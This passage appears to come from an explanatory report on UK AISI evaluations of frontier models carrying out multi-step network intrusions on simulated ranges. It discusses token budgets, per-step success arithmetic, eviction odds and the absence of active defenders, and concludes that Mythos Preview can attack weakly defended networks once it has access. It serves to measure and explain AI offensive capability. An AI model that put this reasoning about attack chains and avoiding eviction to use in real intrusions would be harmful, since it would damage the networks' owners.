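Running out of tokens could also cause late failures. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens, within which the model can retry failed steps. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such limits on seven tests, including this one. They found that newer models tend to make better use of large budgets, and they warn that a failure may mean only that the model ran out of tokens. The same model could therefore finish more often with a larger budget.

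How much an additional attack vector helps depends on how difficulty is distributed across the steps of an intrusion. Suppose an attacker has a 30 percent chance of completing a 32-step attack. If three steps had a 67 percent chance of success each and the other 29 were certain, a vector that let the attacker skip one hard step would raise the overall chance to 45 percent. If all 32 steps were equally hard, skipping one would raise it only to 31 percent.

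The tests also show that performance on single-skill tasks only imperfectly predicts performance on a chain. On AISI's shorter, single-skill tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. On the 32-step network, GLM-5.2 completed 11 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Small differences in skill could explain this gap. If every step were equally hard, those averages would correspond to success rates of about 92 and 95 percent per step. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the results on shorter tasks because it has only a few simulated networks.

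Testers also may not learn how good an attacker is at the later steps of a chain if it gets stuck on the earlier ones. The April version of Mythos Preview failed on a second AISI network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI could not tell how well it would have attacked the equipment. The later version finished that network in 3 of 10 attempts.

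### Differences from a defended network

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and it does not penalize a model for actions that would set off an alert. The designers also made sure there was a route to the target. A real network might have no such route, or several that its owners have overlooked.

Each completion rate thus assumes that the attacker already has a foothold and will not be evicted. Suppose a model finishes 60 percent of its attempts under these conditions. If every step carried an independent 2 percent chance of eviction, the rate would fall to 31 percent. If the attacker also had only a 50 percent chance of getting into the network, it would fall to 16 percent. Raising the chance of eviction to 5 percent per step would lower it further, to about 6 percent.

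AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has access, but AISI cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI plans to build simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions. Tests on those networks could measure how often an attacker loses its access, which these results do not cover.
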